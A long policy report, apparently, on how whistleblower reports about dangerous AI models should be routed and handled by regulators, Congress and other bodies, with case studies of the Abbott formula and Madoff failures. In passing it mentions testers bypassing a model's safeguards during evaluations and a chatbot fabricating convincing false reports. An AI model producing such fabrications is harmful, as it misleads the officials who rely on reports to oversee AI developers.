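Lawmakers have sometimes left it unclear which agency should receive a report. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected employees who told either the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Labor Commissioner usually handles wage and retaliation cases.

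Under the federal AI bill, a tester who filed a retaliation complaint believing it was a confidential tip would be identified to the company, while officials who could act on the model might hear nothing. The U.S. Senate text sends retaliation complaints to the Secretary of Labor and borrows its procedure from aviation law, which requires the Labor Department to notify both the employer and the Federal Aviation Administration of a complaint. The AI bill requires notice to everyone named in the complaint, including the employer, but doesn't name an agency to be told about the danger.

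### How the FDA lost a warning about infant formula

A case from the food industry shows how a report can get lost when one agency forwards it to another. In February 2021 the Labor Department received an emailed complaint about conditions at an Abbott factory in Michigan that made infant formula. According to Shastri (2024), the department took three days to forward the email to an address that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept for such complaints. One of several FDA employees who managed the inbox then archived the email by mistake. Nobody found it until a reporter asked for it in June 2022.

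A second complaint, sent directly to the FDA, also ran into problems. The agency's Detroit office received a paper copy on 26 October 2021, but the copies for its leaders were lost in the mailroom, according to the FDA commissioner's testimony, reported by Fortune (2022). The complaint reached the acting commissioner on 14 February 2022. By then there had been several reports of illness and death among children who consumed formula from the factory. HHS OIG's audit *The Food and Drug Administration’s Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* found that one inspection began 102 days after a whistleblower complaint arrived.

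An Abbott spokesperson told Good Morning America that the October complaint expanded on allegations already sent to OSHA. Two agencies therefore had overlapping warnings, but FDA staff couldn't compare them because the earlier complaint was in an archive.

The second complaint reached the right agency and still took almost four months to reach its leadership, so divided authority was not the only problem. The auditors found that the FDA had not properly assigned responsibility for whistleblower complaints. The agency has since trained more staff to watch the inbox for OSHA's referrals and now gives senior leaders regular reports on open cases.

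### Four ways to route a report

A government could set up a single intake office that receives every report and finds the right agency for it. The US Office of Special Counsel does this for federal employees who disclose wrongdoing or danger. It has 45 days to decide whether a disclosure is probably sound. If so, it refers the disclosure to the head of the agency concerned, who normally has 60 days to investigate and report back. For AI, such an office could consider the weapons test, the investors and the theft together. But 45 days is far too long for the tester to wait, and in 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported a growing backlog. A single office is also easy to disrupt, as when President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel in February 2025.

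Under another design, often called "no wrong door", the employee may go to any authority, and an authority that can't deal with the report must pass it to one that can. Article 11(6) of the EU Directive requires national authorities to do this securely and within a reasonable time, and to tell the employee about the transfer without delay. The AI Office also refers reports outside its remit. Member states send the Commission statistics on reports, investigations and money recovered, but not on referrals, so the statistics don't show how many referred reports get lost.

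The formula case suggests that this duty would fix only part of the problem. The Labor Department forwarded the complaint in three days, which would probably count as a reasonable time, but the failure occurred at the agency that received it. Telling the reporter about the transfer would help, because they could then follow up with the new agency, but an anonymous reporter may have no way to receive the message.

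Lawmakers can instead publish a list of designated bodies and let the employee choose. Britain does this with its list of prescribed persons, which states the subjects each body handles. The report goes straight to a specialist if the worker chooses well, but a worker who chooses the wrong body may lose protection unless they reasonably believed the subject fell within its remit. Prescribed persons must publish figures only for reports they believe fall within their remit, so it is hard to tell how often workers choose wrongly.

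Finally, agencies can put reports in a shared database. Law enforcement agencies across the country can search fraud complaints in the Federal Trade Commission's Consumer Sentinel, which works well for spotting one scam behind thousands of complaints. But the Commission doesn't resolve individual complaints, and an agency that can see a report has no duty to act on it. A database also depends on people entering data correctly. The infant formula auditors recommended that the FDA improve its checks for data entry errors and set clearer rules for passing reports from one of its complaint systems to another.

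| | Speed | Risk of leaks | Who is responsible | Classified information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single intake office | Slow if it has a queue | One transfer, but every secret in one place | Clear until the referral | Possible with cleared staff |
| Duty to refer | Depends on the first recipient | Grows with each transfer | Can lapse between agencies | The first recipient may not be cleared to read it |
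| Designated list | Fast if the employee chooses well | Lowest, with no transfer | Clear for each part, but not for the whole | Only if the list includes a cleared body |
| Shared database | Immediate | Highest, because many people have access | Often nobody | Needs a separate secure system |

For AI companies, the database seems the weakest of the four. Its main advantage is finding patterns among many reports, but there may be only a few dozen serious AI reports over several years. Hundreds of officials might also be able to read details that point to the tester. Agencies could get much of the benefit from a short index of who is handling a case about which company, without the report itself.

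Classified information complicates every design. If a foreign government took the weights, or the company built the model for the military, some of the facts may be secret by law. A state attorney general's staff may lack the clearance to read them, and SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The Office of Special Counsel has a separate procedure for disclosures that involve protected foreign intelligence, which it sends to the National Security Advisor and the congressional intelligence committees instead of the usual agency. An AI intake office would need a similar procedure, and the tester should ask a lawyer about secrecy before sending anything about the theft.

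Gitau and colleagues point to a federal statute that protects employees of government contractors who report wrongdoing. If the tester's company sells its models to a federal agency, the statute might protect a report to that agency's inspector general, who might have staff with security clearances. The statute has exceptions for intelligence work.

### Adding state regulators to the federal bill

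The federal AI bill lists who can receive reports. Gitau and colleagues want to add state regulators and state attorneys general to that list, and to protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law.

The first change may partly confirm what the bill already covers, because its list includes "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", which isn't limited to federal ones. A court could accept California's Attorney General as such an agency when the tester reports a danger. The second change matters more because the bill, as written, protects reports of violations only if the law violated is federal. A contractor who tells California's Attorney General that a developer has ignored its own safety framework would be reporting a breach of SB 53, but neither California law nor the current federal bill would clearly protect them. The federal bill would clearly protect them if both changes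 were made.

Gitau and colleagues accept that this would complicate the law. In a retaliation case, the Labor Department or a federal judge might have to decide whether an employee reasonably believed that a company had broken a California law. They argue that the change is narrow, and that without it the federal law would protect less than some state laws do. Political opposition may be a bigger obstacle, since some members of Congress want to override state AI laws and are unlikely to help states enforce them.

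Even with a longer list, the employee would have to work out what each agency can do. Neither the bill nor the proposed amendment requires a recipient to pass a report on. Congress could require any recipient that lacks authority over a report to forward it within two working days and tell the reporter where it went. It could also require the recipient to keep the case open until a named official at the new agency confirmed receipt. Under this rule, someone at the Labor Department would probably have noticed within a week that the FDA had not picked up the formula complaint.

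## Can Congress act on what an AI insider tells it?

The tester can write to Congress without first working out which agency handles weapons tests, stolen weights or false statements to investors, because a member can ask about all three. A committee can also demand the company's records and question its executives under oath. But no committee can order the company to postpone the release, and nobody in Congress has a legal duty to act on the tester's report.

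### Does telling Congress count as a protected disclosure?

The federal AI bill would protect disclosures to any member or committee of Congress. The Senate text would also protect people who testify in a congressional investigation or help with one, so the tester would be protected when answering a committee's follow-up questions as well as when sending the first letter. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, think that fears of highly speculative future harms probably wouldn't qualify, so measured test results would be safer to report than a forecast. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

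SB 53 offers less certainty because, as LawAI warns, the "federal authority" on its list of recipients may not include members of Congress. California's older statute, § 1102.5, protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. A congressional committee might well qualify once it has opened an inquiry, but the information must disclose a violation of law. A private letter to one member about a danger that breaks no law is therefore the hardest disclosure to defend.

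Several older federal laws name Congress, though each covers only certain workers.

| Law | Whose reports it covers | Subject | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Mainly employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud and securities violations | Any member or committee |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | Railway workers | Violations of railway safety law; misuse of public safety funds | Any member or committee, or the Government Accountability Office |
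| Federal contractor statute | Employees of government contractors | Serious waste or lawbreaking on a contract; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A member, or a committee's representative |
| Energy Reorganization Act | Nuclear workers | Nuclear safety | Protects testimony before Congress |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report securities violations | Securities violations | Not named; the report must go to the SEC |

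A Google or Meta employee who suspects that the company has deceived its shareholders can use the first of these laws. The tester works for a privately held developer, so the contractor statute looks more promising if the company sells its models to a federal agency. The tester should ask a lawyer whether the danger would have to be connected to that contract.

### From the first message to a hearing

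A member's staff will almost always read the report first, and they may spend most of their day helping constituents with passports and pensions. The House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds trains staff and advises them in confidence on particular cases. It cannot receive reports, so the tester has to approach a member or a committee.

The office's *Whistleblower Intake Checklist* divides the work into intake, prioritisation, referral and follow-up. At intake, staff ask whether the reporter has a lawyer, how they got the information, whether the law restricts its release, who could back it up and who else has received it. They should also explain what the office can't do and avoid promising a result or a date.

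The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Congress’ Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers* recommends that staff ask for a summary before asking for documents, because an employer may accuse the whistleblower of theft. If the office needs a file, staff should send the whistleblower a link to an official House account, so that the House's lawyers will hear about any subpoena for the file. Congress can receive and use trade secrets freely, but the person who hands them over may still face legal restrictions.

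The office then decides whether to pursue the matter, based on the member's interests and committee seats. Committees can issue subpoenas but individual members can't, and the majority party chairs every committee. Some committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, while others require a vote or the minority's agreement. For the stolen weights, the tester might choose the House subcommittee on cybersecurity. For the misleading summary, the Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley might be a better choice, since it is already investigating how OpenAI tests its models.

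Most inquiries start with a letter to the company. The company can ignore the letter, but lying to a committee in an investigation is a federal crime. If the answers are poor, the committee can subpoena records or hold a hearing. If the company refuses to comply with a subpoena, enforcing it in court can take months.

Before sending a letter or using the information in a hearing, staff should let the whistleblower check the draft for mistakes and identifying details. The tester could then make sure that a letter asks about all the safety tests, not just this one.

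A member's office can also refer the report to an agency, or to an agency's inspector general if a government contract is involved. The tester would be safer reporting to California's Attorney General directly than relying on a member to forward the report. SB 53 protects a covered employee's own report to the Attorney General, and a copy that arrives through Congress might not count as one.

### Who keeps the tester's name secret?

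Congressional staff can't guarantee confidentiality, and the office's *Maintaining Whistleblower Confidentiality* (2021) instructs them to tell whistleblowers so early on. It also reminds them that when few people know the information, the facts alone can identify the whistleblower.

In January 2021, the House adopted a rule that forbids its members and staff to knowingly make a whistleblower's identity public. The rule allows disclosure if the whistleblower consents in writing or has already gone public, or if two-thirds of a committee vote that disclosure is in the public interest. Members of both chambers had threatened to expose whistleblowers during the dispute over President Trump's 2019 call with Ukraine's president, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New Rule Prohibits House Members from Disclosing Identity of Whistleblowers*.

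The rule would give the tester little protection. It covers only people who report under a federal law that gives them a right to tell Congress, and no such law clearly covers reports of danger at a private AI company. The rule should apply if the federal AI bill passes. Even then, it forbids only public disclosure, so an aide could still mention a name privately to the company's lobbyist. It also doesn't bind senators, and in February 2020 Senator Rand Paul read the name of the alleged Ukraine whistleblower aloud on the Senate floor.

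The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause offers a different protection by preventing courts from questioning members of Congress about their legislative work, including investigations. If the company sued the tester and demanded a House office's emails, the House's lawyers could use the clause to resist. But the privilege belongs to the member, who can choose not to use it. It also may not cover helping a constituent with an agency problem, so the tester's lawyer should ask the office to treat the report as part of its oversight work.

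The same clause would make it very hard to sue a member who named the tester in a speech in the chamber. In practice, confidentiality depends on each office's good sense. The National Whistleblower Center criticises the current system as inconsistent, because each office may have its own procedures and training. The House's ombuds office trains staff there but doesn't serve the Senate. In 2021, its first full year of training, it worked with 224 member offices, about half the House, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Two Years Later, House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds Reports Success*.

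### When the information is classified

Every member of Congress can receive classified information, but staff need a security clearance. The law protects a classified disclosure only if it goes through an approved channel, so the tester must not put anything classified in an email or a web form.

Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies have a special route under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. Broadly, it works like this:

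1. The person reports an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in an intelligence programme, to an inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern appears credible.
3. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible or doesn't pass it on accurately, the person can contact the committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

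An engineer who adapts a model for an intelligence agency might qualify. An ordinary AI employee probably wouldn't, even if a foreign government had stolen the company's model weights. The route can take three weeks, and officials don't always follow it. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held the Ukraine complaint past the seven-day limit, and the committees received it only after a public dispute.

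### What earlier disclosures changed

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave thousands of pages of internal research to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. Two weeks later the company paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram. Haugen's documents probably caused the pause, since the company had kept the plan through months of criticism from lawmakers and attorneys general. But it acted before her Senate testimony on 5 October, so the press deserves more credit than Congress.

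Congress moved more slowly. Two senators who had led the hearings introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, and the Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House let it lapse. State attorneys general made more use of the research. They announced a joint investigation in November 2021, and dozens of them sued Meta in October 2023.

In 2024, OpenAI insiders asked the SEC to investigate the company's restrictive non-disclosure agreements, and a copy of their letter went to Senator Chuck Grassley. On 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's safety commitments. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* links the senators' letter to both the complaint and press reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests.

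The senators asked whether OpenAI would let the government test its next model before release. About ten days later, Altman said the company was working on an agreement to do so, and it signed one in late August. The letter may have sped this up, but talks were already under way. OpenAI had also dropped its worst terms for departing employees in May, before the complaint. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the employee agreements.

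On 17 September 2024, a Senate subcommittee heard from former staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta and a former OpenAI director. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, testified that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced models because of weaknesses in its security. He and other witnesses asked for whistleblower protection, and Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act eight months later. Its sponsors argued that restrictive agreements discouraged disclosures to the federal government, including Congress (Office of Senator Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Insiders therefore probably helped to produce the bill, though Bullock and Arnold give much of the credit to the public controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements, which began in the press.

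Two hearings about Meta followed in 2025. In April, Sarah Wynn-Williams testified that the company had worked "hand in glove" with the Chinese government on censorship (CBS News, *Meta whistleblower tells senators Facebook worked "hand in glove" with Chinese government*). The hearing let her speak publicly a few weeks after an arbitrator had barred her from promoting her memoir. In September, two former researchers told senators that Meta had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality, which the company denied. It is hard to trace a new law or a change at Meta to either hearing.

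### Congress learns about AI from the newspapers

No current AI employee is publicly known to have taken new evidence to Congress in 2026, although a confidential report could have gone unnoticed. Members have mostly relied on the companies and the press. Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI in response to the company's own report on the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In late November, senior Democrats demanded new restrictions after press reports of safety alarms inside AI companies (Mills, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, 2026).

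Former employees have spoken in public. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the "Right to Warn" signatories, testified to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. In his opening statement, published in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he gave about a 50% chance that companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. His forecast helps senators see where the industry may be going, but he had left OpenAI two years before the breach, so he couldn't tell them from experience what its executives knew about it.

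Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a letter on X that drew more than 100 million views. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the letter with uniting three senators behind one bill despite their very different views on AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that days later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The two had been working on AI legislation since 2023, so Coxon's letter can explain only the new urgency. Coxon testified in October, but to the New York City Council rather than Congress.

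An insider could have filled gaps in what OpenAI told Representative Greg Casar. On 10 August, Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security failures. Both companies answered in part, according to Casar's office. Casar complained that OpenAI hadn't released its logs and gave it until 15 September to answer in full.

OpenAI's reply of 31 August also left out the two employees' reported warnings about weak monitoring. Lawmakers pointed this out in October, according to Constantin, but only after the press had reported the warnings. Either employee could have told Casar's staff what was missing as soon as the reply arrived. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) also relied on the press in September, when it cited reports that OpenAI had limited an independent audit to one week of data. An insider might have known what happened in the other weeks.

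Even with better information, Casar could not have issued a subpoena, because he belongs to the minority party. In August, he and 18 other Democrats had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings with AI executives, according to Common Dreams.

### Is it worth telling Congress?

Congress can change the law, which no other recipient on the tester's list can do. A senator could use a report of a dangerous but lawful release to argue for making such releases illegal. Congress changed the law fairly quickly after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. House investigators found a memo in which an Enron vice president, Sherron Watkins, had warned the chief executive about the accounts. She testified in February 2002, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law that July. But the reform came after the collapse, and a second accounting scandal, at WorldCom, did at least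 as much as her testimony to get it passed.

The tester needs a faster response. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, the two parties' leaders on the House cybersecurity subcommittee took 13 days to request a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Casar's group wrote after 20 days. Hawley opened his investigation after seven weeks and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. All of these responses would come too late for a release in eight days, even though the breach was already public and the members didn't have to check a confidential source.

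A committee chair who trusted the tester's lawyer could act faster by calling the company's chief executive that afternoon with the tester's question about the raw results. The company wouldn't have to answer, but an executive who expects to defend the launch at a televised hearing has a good reason to check the results again.

The chair would probably need help to judge the answer. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and few members have staff who could interpret a biological weapons test. Members can bring in outside experts. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, planned a private briefing on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) describes the meeting as bipartisan. But finding someone to assess the tester's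 own evidence within a week would be as hard for a committee as for an attorney general.

Politics may also determine what happens to a report. A member might ignore a warning about a company that employs many constituents, or use a weak one to attack a company that supports the other party. AI is less partisan than many subjects. The federal whistleblower bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and members of both parties are questioning OpenAI. The tester could reduce the risk by approaching a committee whose chair and senior minority member already work together. Writing to twenty offices at once would increase the chance of a reply, but also the chance of a leak.

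If Congress passes the AI bill, the tester could report to a committee and the Attorney General on the same day, with clear protection for both reports. If it doesn't, the lawyer should send the report to the Attorney General first and approach Congress only after checking whether the contractor statute applies. The lawyer could also ask a committee how it handles such reports without naming the tester or the company. An office that offers a named contact, a secure way to send files and a promise to show drafts before using them is probably safer than one that only asks for the documents.

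## What must a recipient be able and obliged to do?

No American recipient on the tester's list has a legal duty to answer the tester's report, and some also lack the capacity to do much with it. Capacity depends on a recipient's staff, security, legal powers and speed.

In the 2000s, the SEC had more capacity than any organisation that now receives reports about AI. It employed thousands of finance specialists and could demand records from any firm it regulated. It still missed a multibillion-dollar fraud that several people had described to it in detail.

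### Sixteen years of warnings about Bernard Madoff

In December 2008, Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, then searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people to find out why the agency hadn't caught him. Kotz told a Senate committee that the SEC had received six substantive complaints (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009).

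| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| 1992 | An unregistered investment company was promising "100%" safe returns. The SEC learned that it placed all its money through Madoff. |
| 2000, 2001 and 2005 | One person sent three versions of a detailed analysis. The last listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". |
| 2003 | A respected hedge fund manager doubted that Madoff was making the trades he claimed, and noted that nobody else could reproduce his results. |
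| 2004 | SEC examiners found emails at another firm that explained, step by step, why Madoff had to be misrepresenting his trades. |
| 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million suspected a sophisticated scheme "on a massive scale". |
| 2006 and 2008 | A "concerned citizen" reported a major scandal, and later added that Madoff kept two sets of records. |

The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations of Madoff's investment business. But according to the consultants Kotz hired, the most important step in checking for a Ponzi scheme is to ask an independent party whether the trades took place, and the SEC never finished that step.

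The SEC came close to checking Madoff's trades with outside parties several times. In 1992 its examiners wanted records from the company that keeps track of who owns American securities, but they got them from Madoff instead. In one of the later examinations, staff drafted a request to the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body but didn't send it, because the data would have taken too long to review. In another, a financial institution replied that Madoff's account showed no transactions for the period. The official who received the reply didn't follow it up, and the examiners on the case said they had never seen it.

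Those two examinations were open at the same time in different offices, and neither office knew about the other's until Madoff told one of the teams.

The most detailed complaint led to an enforcement investigation, but the staff who handled it were relatively inexperienced and didn't understand the analysis. They were sceptical almost from the start and turned down the complainant's offers of more evidence. They spent most of their time on side issues, such as whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser, and accepted his evasive answers.

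The SEC had picked out the complaints and opened cases. This weakens its defence that many tips lead nowhere and that a tip's value is easier to see after the fraud has collapsed. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009) quotes Kotz's conclusion that the SEC had "more than ample information" to justify a thorough investigation. Several private firms had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest, even though they had no power to demand anything.

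Kotz found no evidence that anyone had bribed the staff or that senior officials had interfered. The failed inquiries also did harm, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him. An AI company could likewise say it had been examined by a regulator that only asked a few questions about a weapons test and closed the file.

### What an authority needs to test a safety report

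To judge whether "minor" was fair, an official has to understand how the company ran the test. One common design compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Suppose 4 out of 20 people can plan a difficult laboratory procedure without the model. If 6 out of 20 can do it with the model, the difference could easily be chance and "minor" might be reasonable, but it isn't reasonable if 15 out of 20 can. The official should also ask who graded the plans, whether the graders knew which group each plan came from, and whether the testers had bypassed the model's safeguards. A lawyer could learn to ask these questions, but a specialist is more likely to notice when an answer makes no sense.

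European law only partly covers this. The Whistleblower Directive's chapter on *External Reporting and Follow-Up* requires member states to give their authorities "adequate resources", without defining adequate. Staff who handle reports must have specific training in doing so, but that rule does not require knowledge of a report's subject, which the SEC's investigators lacked.

An authority has to protect both the tester's name and the contents of the report, which could help someone build a weapon. The American tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), keeps information about an informant in a separate file from the tax examination, and only staff who need to know learn that an informant exists. An AI authority could likewise give its biologist the test results without the tester's name.

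In the European Union, an official who receives a report but isn't responsible for handling it must keep the reporter's identity secret and promptly forward the report unaltered. Authorities also may not use a company's trade secrets for anything beyond following up the report, which should reassure an AI company that its designs won't end up in an unrelated case.

The authority then needs evidence, and getting it takes more than a power to demand documents. The Madoff case shows the risk of relying on records from the suspect. An official who gets test logs from the AI company should check at least some of them against another source. An outside evaluator might have its own copy of the results, or the authority could repeat a few of the tests. To repeat them, it would need access to the model with the safeguards off and a way to confirm that the company had supplied the version it was about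 to release.

The company may also hear about the inquiry early. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission say that some confidentiality agreements require employees to tell their employer about any contact with law enforcement, which gives the company time to prepare its answers. It would be safer for the recipient to order the company to preserve its records before interviewing anyone.

All this has to happen before the release, so an authority needs a fast procedure for imminent danger. It should have someone on call to read urgent reports, experts already under contract, and a draft order complete except for the company's name. European law lets member states allow authorities to put serious breaches first when they receive a lot of reports, but it sets no shorter deadline for reports of those breaches.

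Acting quickly can also reduce the reporter's privacy. The US Office of Special Counsel, which receives reports from federal employees, normally needs their consent to reveal who they are. It can do so without consent if it decides that an imminent danger to public health or safety makes disclosure necessary. An AI law with a similar exception could expose the people with the most urgent warnings, so it should at least require officials to try to act without revealing the reporter's name first.

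### Six duties a law could impose

A recipient's duties can range from a short acknowledgement to a full investigation. The table compares four sets of rules.

| Duty | National authorities under the EU Directive | US Office of Special Counsel | California Attorney General, for AI reports | Federal AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Within 7 days | No deadline for reports of wrongdoing | None | None |
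| Assess | Must follow up diligently | Within 45 days | Must refer hotline calls to the right authority | None |
| Investigate | Only if the assessment calls for it | Can order the agency concerned to investigate and report, normally within 60 days | None | None |
| Give feedback | Within 3 months, or 6 if justified | Sends the reporter a copy of the agency's findings, with an exception for criminal cases | None | None |
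| Explain a refusal to act | Yes, when closing minor or repeated reports | Yes, and must name other offices to try | None | None |
| Publish totals | Statistics go to the European Commission each year | Annual report to Congress | From January 2027, for reports from covered employees | None |

The federal AI bill protects the person who sends a report but places no duties on the recipient. A regulator could therefore lawfully delete the tester's email without reading it, even though the employer could break the law by firing the tester for sending it.

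The Directive has the most demanding written requirements of the four. An authority must acknowledge a report unless the reporter doesn't want an acknowledgement or sending one would endanger their anonymity. It must also tell the reporter the final outcome of any investigation, within the limits of national law. But the duty to follow up diligently is weaker than it sounds, because the Directive counts closing the case as follow-up. An authority could fully comply by reading the tester's report, deciding that it was wrong and saying so after 12 weeks.

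Nobody seems to know how often authorities meet these deadlines. The yearly statistics that member states send to the European Commission don't have to show how long anything took. The Directive requires penalties for employers that retaliate and for anyone who reveals a reporter's identity, but not for an authority that answers late. (A reporter who hears nothing in time may gain protection for going public, which puts some pressure on the authority.)

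### An office that can order an investigation

The Office of Special Counsel has a power that none of the AI recipients has. The United States Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title sets out the steps behind the 45-day and 60-day limits:

1. The office orders an investigation if it finds a "substantial likelihood" of wrongdoing or danger. Until 2017 it had only 15 days to decide.
2. The head of the agency concerned must sign a written report that describes the investigation, the evidence, any violations and what the agency will do about them. The office can agree in writing to a later deadline.
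3. The whistleblower normally receives a copy and has 15 days to comment.
4. The office judges whether the findings look reasonable, and can ask for more. It then sends everything to the President and the relevant committees of Congress. If the agency misses its deadline, the office tells them that instead.

The agency investigates itself, which is a weakness. The whistleblower's comments reduce it a little, because an insider can point out what the investigators avoided.

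In one recent case, employees of the federal agency that inspects mines reported that it had labelled active mines in US Pacific territories "abandoned", which let it skip compulsory inspections. The investigation confirmed this, and the Labor Department's inspector general issued an urgent safety alert before the investigation had finished.

Only federal workers can use the procedure, so the tester can't. A scientist at the government's AI testing center could use it if managers there suppressed the tester's warning. Congress could also adapt the procedure for companies. An authority would order the AI developer to answer specific questions by a deadline, and the chief executive would sign the answer. The tester would see the answer, or at least a summary, and could point out errors.

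The Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* shows how the procedure works under pressure.

| Fiscal year | New reports of wrongdoing | Referred to agency heads | Assessed within 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928 | 27 | 99.3% |
| 2023 | 1,237 | 19 | 99.8% |
| 2024 | 1,757 | 28 | 98.9% |
| 2025 | 2,535 | 23 | 97.0% |

The office almost always meets its deadline. But new reports nearly tripled in three years while referrals stayed between 19 and 28 a year, so the share that led to an ordered investigation fell from about 3% to under 1%. The steady number of referrals looks like a limit on what the staff can handle, although the extra reports may have been mostly weak, duplicated or outside the office's remit. The office has about 123 people for all its work, most of which concerns other kinds of complaint.

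Over the four years, agencies that investigated confirmed at least part of the whistleblower's report in about two-thirds of the cases with a recorded result. This suggests that the reports the office selects are often sound, but it doesn't show how many sound reports the office closed.

The Office of Special Counsel posts agencies' findings and whistleblowers' comments on its website. Under its previous head, it also promised that once 60 days had passed, it would post the type of allegation it had referred to each agency, according to *OSC's 2024 Accomplishments Include Record-Breaking Results and First-Ever Actions* (2025). This is a sensible compromise for AI too, because a company would have time to respond before anyone outside learned of the allegation.

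### What the nuclear regulator publishes

Nuclear power is closer to AI in that a few private companies run complicated systems that could cause a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes reports, which it calls allegations, directly from these companies' workers. It received 261 in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*, and each typically contained one to three concerns.

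Over five years, the NRC confirmed about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear material. An AI authority should expect a similar mix of confirmed and unconfirmed reports. A low confirmation rate doesn't mean that workers are reporting in bad faith or that unconfirmed reports are a waste of time.

At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, for example, allegations from workers rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024, which led the NRC to look at the plant more closely. One inspection team interviewed 12 people from four departments and concluded that they felt free to raise safety concerns, although most were hesitant to use the company's programme for doing so. In a separate evaluation led by a specialist in safety culture, a team interviewed about 75 of the operations staff, who run the reactors. It found that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators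 unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns with their superiors. Follow-up interviews in March 2025 found no new problems.

The NRC used the number of reports to decide where to look, and a specialist found what a general inspection of other departments had missed. An AI authority with several vague reports about the same company might also use their number to decide where to look, even if no single report justified an investigation.

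The NRC can do this partly because it licenses the plants and has its own inspectors working at them, whereas no AI authority has comparable licensing powers or on-site inspectors.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also updates its figures every month, with separate lists of allegations received, open and confirmed. Its *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* counts the unfinished cases at each plant, so outsiders can see where they are building up. The commission publishes no figures for most small companies, because colleagues could more easily guess who had complained. AI authorities will have this problem with large companies too, if only a few people at each make a report. They could instead publish one total for the whole industry and state how many cases they investigated.

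The 2024 report gives no targets or results for how quickly the NRC answered workers or resolved their safety concerns. It mentions that investigations of alleged retaliation can take up to a year. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had confirmed none of the retaliation concerns it received in 2024, and most of those that warranted investigation were still open.

But the NRC does check other recipients' work. Thirty-nine states regulate some nuclear materials under agreements with it, and in 2024 it reviewed 13 of their programmes. Those 13 had received 182 allegations in a year, and reviewers read the files on 85 of them. They found that the states had responded promptly and appropriately and adequately protected people's identities. Reading the files is a much better test of a recipient than a statistic about deadlines. The European Commission could review files from a sample of national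 authorities in a similar way.

### Two people and 14,000 tips

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied four agencies that take reports from the public: the SEC, the IRS, the Federal Trade Commission and the Labor Department's OSHA. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others*, published in March 2026, mainly covers how these agencies protect people who report. It doesn't compare whether the agencies must reply to those people, but officials' complaints about their workload are relevant to any law that would require agencies to do more.

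SEC officials told GAO that two people had submitted over 14,000 tips in fiscal 2024. In its 2023 report, the IRS said it had received hundreds of purely speculative claims, and that answering them took far more work than they were worth. Some of the burden comes from people seeking awards. Since 2020 the SEC has been able to bar anyone who files three or more award claims unrelated to the case in question, though it has used this rule against only a few people. It also uses tests that block automated submissions.

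Because AI authorities don't offer awards, they will probably receive fewer weak reports than the SEC does. But the few serious reports may still arrive among many that aren't. Anyone can use a chatbot to write a long, convincing and false account of a weapons test, and an authority that accepts anonymous reports can't easily check whether the sender works at an AI company.

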